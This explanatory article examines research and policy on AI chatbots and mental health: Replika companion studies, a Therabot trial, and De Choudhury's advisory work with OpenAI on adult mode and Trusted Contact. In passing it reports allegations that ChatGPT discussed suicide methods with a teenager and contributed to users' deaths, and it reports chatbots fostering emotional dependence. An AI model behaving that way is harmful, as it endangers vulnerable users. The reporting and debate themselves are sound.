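Even if a chatbot's replies are good, using it regularly may leave someone worse off. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), De Choudhury's former student Koustuv Saha and researchers in Finland, Singapore and the US looked for effects on the lives of people who use chatbots as friends or partners. De Choudhury is not an author, but the study's design builds on her Reddit research. The team identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" between January 2023 and February 2025, and collected everything they had posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

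They did the same for three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. Matching on earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress left 1,984 companion users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. The team then estimated

*effect = (companion users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)*

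This removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as companion users having always been lonelier. The main estimates for distress, in percentage points of a person's posts, were:

| Posts that a classifier marked as expressing | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
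| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

For loneliness, this is roughly one extra post in every 200. The paper also reports that companion users expressed 63% to 106% more loneliness than matched users, but these percentages look much larger because lonely posts are rare. According to the paper's figures, the gap opened mainly because lonely language fell in the other groups, while it hardly rose among companion users.

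Companion users also showed gains. They came to use more language that a standard dictionary classes as interpersonal than all three comparison groups did, and they expressed more grief than the chatbot and voice assistant groups. Yuan and colleagues count the expressions of grief as a possible benefit, since putting grief into words can help a person work through it, but they could equally mean that people had more to grieve.

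Interviews conducted in 2025 with 18 users of AI companions in the United States suggest how both effects could arise. One man prepared for a difficult conversation with a friend by practicing on a fictional character who resembled her. Others valued having a listener who was always available and never judged them. But one woman stopped seeing a need for friends, saying "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She tried to put human contact first but ended up in bed chatting with her companion. Another user's companion suggested reaching out to people when the user had nobody to contact.

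The Reddit comparison cannot establish that AI companions cause loneliness. People choose when to start using one, and a breakup or a death could lead someone both to start and to write sadder posts for a year. The method also cannot remove the effects of an event that affected only one group. In early 2023, Replika abruptly withdrew erotic roleplay, which distressed many users, and some of that distress may be in the data. A person's first post in a Replika forum may also come long after they first used the app.

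The classifiers are another weakness. They learned to recognize depression and suicidal thoughts from posts in forums on those subjects, a kind of proxy label that failed when De Choudhury's lab tested it on patients. They were about 90% accurate on similar posts, but nobody checked their results against diagnoses of the companion users. The findings justify a better study and concern about heavy use, but they are weak evidence that any one person should give up a companion.

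### A trial that found benefit

The best way to test whether a chatbot affects mental health is to assign people to it at random, as researchers at Dartmouth College have done. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot, a therapy chatbot the team had built, for four weeks, while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom questionnaire fell by about 6 points with Therabot and about 2.6 points without it.

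This result is compatible with the less favorable ones. The Dartmouth team trained Therabot on dialogues written for therapy, and staff monitored its messages for safety. Replika was designed for companionship, and no clinician was monitoring its users. The trial also measured symptoms over weeks in people who had signed up for treatment, whereas the Reddit study followed the language of self-selected users for a year. The benchmarks measured replies without involving patients. A chatbot could give less practical advice than a doctor and still help someone more than no treatment would.

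The trial weakens the broadest reading of the 2023 paper, since a chatbot without human feelings apparently relieved symptoms. It leaves open whether such a chatbot could replace a therapist, because the comparison group was on a waiting list and saw no therapist as part of the study. But many of the people De Choudhury and her colleagues had in mind in 2023 live where there is no psychiatrist, so a waiting list is the more realistic comparison for them.

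## Advising OpenAI and public bodies

De Choudhury publicly argues that companies should change how chatbots behave, and she does not tell people in distress to stay away from them. She makes much the same argument about social media. Both companies and health bodies have asked for her advice.

### When a chatbot should stop

Google is funding her project on this question, Exiting Harmful Reliance, through its 2025 Academic Research Awards. De Choudhury and Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang of the University of Southern California are reviewing real and synthetic chat transcripts with clinicians, looking for language patterns that signal risk. De Choudhury is also studying design changes that could keep a conversation from leading someone toward self-harm. In Georgia Tech's *Researchers Look to Maker Safer AI Through Google Awards*, she pointed out that a chatbot will keep talking as long as the user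 wants, which may be bad for someone in crisis, and said that sometimes "the right response is to stop and suggest talking to a human."

Ending the conversation can also do harm, as the interviews by Song and colleagues showed, and a referral helps only if the user has somewhere to go. Rosa Arriaga, a colleague of De Choudhury's with a grant from the same program, notes that some people turn to LLMs because they have no insurance and cannot afford a therapist. The project therefore has to determine when a handover would do more good than another reply. Transcripts can help clinicians recognize danger, but they rarely show what happened to the user afterward.

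### Social media laws and public health

De Choudhury told *Wired* that technology companies "are barely scratching the surface" of what they could do for young users. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the interview, she opposes outright bans because teenagers also use apps such as TikTok and Instagram to explore their identities, find communities and learn about mental health. She would prefer laws that push companies to rethink the mechanisms that keep young people scrolling longer than they are comfortable with.

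Her position fits the evidence in *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, a 2023 report by a US National Academies committee on which she served. The committee found that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, although it can harm some young people and help others. The committee recommended industry standards, better access to platform data for researchers, and media literacy education.

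In 2026 she applied similar reasoning to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. For users under 18, it will also limit daily use, restrict late-night access and silence notifications during school hours.

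De Choudhury called the settlement "a reasonable start" in comments to Georgia Tech. She said that research has not established whether less screen time improves mental health, and that how young people spend the time matters too. A Georgia Tech-led study of more than 10,000 adolescents is now examining how TikTok's recommendations and passive viewing affect them. De Choudhury also expects teenagers whom Meta shuts out between midnight and 6 a.m. to move to TikTok or another site. The settlement partly allows for this, since the exact time limits and some of the payment depend on whether TikTok and YouTube adopt similar measures. She wants some of the money spent on training parents and teachers, who did not grow up with social media.

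De Choudhury's recommendations on data went further than the settlement. She argued that minors cannot meaningfully consent to companies using their data to build AI models, and she recommended a federal "right to be forgotten" like the European Union's, which would let people ask companies to delete their data. Deleting a post does not remove what a model has already learned from it, so the right would work best if people used it before training. She is also asking for people to have more control over their data than the Reddit users in her 2016 study had.

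Her other public roles mostly concern loneliness and suicide. According to AcademyHealth, a US organization for health services research, she has worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on suicide prevention. She also contributed to the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on social connection, which compared the effect of social disconnection on early death to that of smoking up to 15 cigarettes a day, and has advised the World Health Organization on its loneliness initiative. The organization's Commission on Social Connection reported in 2025 that loneliness affects about one in six people worldwide and linked it to roughly 871,000 deaths a year. Estimates of such deaths come mostly from studies that follow people over time, which cannot fully separate the effects of loneliness from those of the illness and poverty that often accompany it.

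### OpenAI's Expert Council

OpenAI began consulting outside experts on well-being in 2025. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide that April, and his family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI described a council that would advise on its products, research and policies, but said that it "remains accountable for the choices we make."

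The company introduced the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists its first eight members:

- David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, who studies how social media affects young people
- Mathilde Cerioli of the nonprofit everyone.AI, who studies AI and child development
- Munmun De Choudhury
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College who creates digital games for mental health
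- Sara Johansen of Stanford University, a physician who works on digital mental health
- David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies technology for treating depression and anxiety
- Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford, who studies the effects of video games and social media
- Robert Ross, a former pediatrician who led a large health foundation in California

Georgia Tech's *Professor to Advise OpenAI on Improving Well-Being Through ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the company invited De Choudhury for her knowledge of how digital resources affect young people's mental health. Members of the advisory group meet OpenAI's staff regularly to discuss how AI should behave in sensitive situations and what safeguards users need. They can question a product but have no power to stop it. Before the group formally launched, some members helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build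 first and how to word its alerts to parents of a distressed teenager.

By June 2026, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) listed only six members, including De Choudhury, and still called them "this initial group." Johansen and Przybylski were no longer listed. Johansen had joined OpenAI by August, when the company's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted her as its head of mental health and well-being product policy.

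Critics objected to the council's makeup from the start. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025), citing the technology site Ars Technica, noted that none of the eight members specialized in suicide prevention. A month earlier, more than forty experts had urged OpenAI to involve people with that experience. De Choudhury comes closest, having advised the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention since 2023 and studied suicidal language for about a decade. But detecting risk in what people write is different from treating suicidal patients or running a crisis line. OpenAI also consults a network of more than 250 physicians, some of whom work in crisis intervention and test ChatGPT's replies. This fills some of the gap in expertise, but it does not put a suicide prevention specialist on the council.

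### The dispute over sexual content

Hours after the company introduced the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff. The company planned to release this "adult mode" in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They warned that AI-written erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age limit. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." The company had already told the council it intended to go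 ahead.

The Decoder describes the objection as a vote, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, drawing on the same report, describes a unanimous warning. Neither names the member who made the remark or gives De Choudhury's view. If the objection was unanimous, she shared it, but her reasons may have differed from those reported in the press.

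The council had reason to worry about minors, because OpenAI's age-detection software had at one point mistaken about 12% of them for adults. At that rate, it would have let through about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who were users each week. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Its employees had raised other concerns, including compulsive use and a drift toward more extreme material.

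In early March OpenAI delayed the feature again, saying that it had more important work to do and that adult mode was still coming. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) recounts several reasons besides the council's objection:

- Engineers struggled to train models to write erotica after earlier training had taught them to avoid it, and the new training data led to scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.
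- Some employees doubted that the product fit OpenAI's mission.
- Some investors saw too little profit in it to justify the damage to the company's reputation.
- Age prediction still made too many mistakes.

The council's advice was evidently not enough by itself to stop adult mode, since OpenAI kept working on it for weeks after the January meeting. The advice may still have influenced OpenAI, which said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. Attachment was one of the council's two main concerns. Replika's withdrawal of erotic roleplay gave OpenAI another reason for caution, since a company that launches such a feature too early may hurt people again by removing it.

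OpenAI has since tightened its rules for minors. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules apply when users say they are under 18 or the software estimates that they are.

### Trusted Contact

De Choudhury has commented individually on another OpenAI product, Trusted Contact, which the company launched in May 2026 after consulting the council. An adult user names another adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. Trained reviewers then examine the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send an alert. The alert mentions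 self-harm in general terms and includes no part of the chat.

In OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), De Choudhury called the feature "a step forward to human empowerment, especially during moments of vulnerability." Her research on social media had left open who should act when a program flags someone as at risk. Trusted Contact offers one answer, in which a reviewer checks the flag and a friend responds, and the user agrees to both in advance. This is a clear improvement on scanning people who never asked for help. But at launch OpenAI published no figures on how many alerts would be false or how many crises the software would miss, and research in De Choudhury's field has shown how much those figures matter.

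The feature also protects only people who have set it up. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that it was difficult to locate and that someone in crisis might struggle to set it up. Users could choose a contact while they are well, but they would then have little reason to search the settings for the feature.

### Company money and independence

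De Choudhury once worked for Microsoft. She now receives research money from Google and advises OpenAI. All three companies offer chatbots of the kind she studies. When OpenAI announced the council, it did not say whether it would pay the members.

A company can influence research without dictating its results. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and argued that such funding improves a company's public image and influences which questions scientists ask. Exiting Harmful Reliance is a useful project, but its question suits its funder, Google. The company could adopt a better rule for ending conversations and keep its chatbot on the market, but it might be less receptive to a study of whether people should use such products for emotional support at all.

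Advisory councils raise a related concern, since a company can point to its advisers when critics ask for outside control. OpenAI has reason to want that protection, because by March 2026 it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Ryan McBain, who studies chatbots' answers about suicide at the research organization RAND, welcomed new safety features at OpenAI and Meta in 2025 but called them incremental. DRG News (2025) quoted him as saying that without independent benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards, the public still relies on companies "to self-regulate." *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports a similar view from those experts, who said that OpenAI must first prove that it can be trusted. *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, by the children's advocacy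 group Common Sense Media, calls for outside testing of the alerts to parents, because nobody outside the company knows how often they fail or arrive late.

There are good arguments in De Choudhury's defense. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for all its users at once, which no academic paper can do, and the advice on parental controls did affect what the company built. Her lab has also published unflattering results about OpenAI's models, such as o1's weak diagnoses of simulated patients. Much of that work predates the council, but she has co-written more critical papers about LLMs since joining it. If press reports are accurate, the council also opposed a product that OpenAI's chief executive had personally announced and expected to bring in revenue.

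Johansen's move to OpenAI may give the council's concerns a stronger advocate inside the company, but advisers who might want a job there have a reason to be agreeable. The larger problem is that outsiders cannot see most of the advice. OpenAI published De Choudhury's praise for Trusted Contact on its website, but the public learned of the council's objection to adult mode from *The Wall Street Journal*. If OpenAI published the council's advice and its own responses, people could judge how independent the advisers are and how often the company listens to them.
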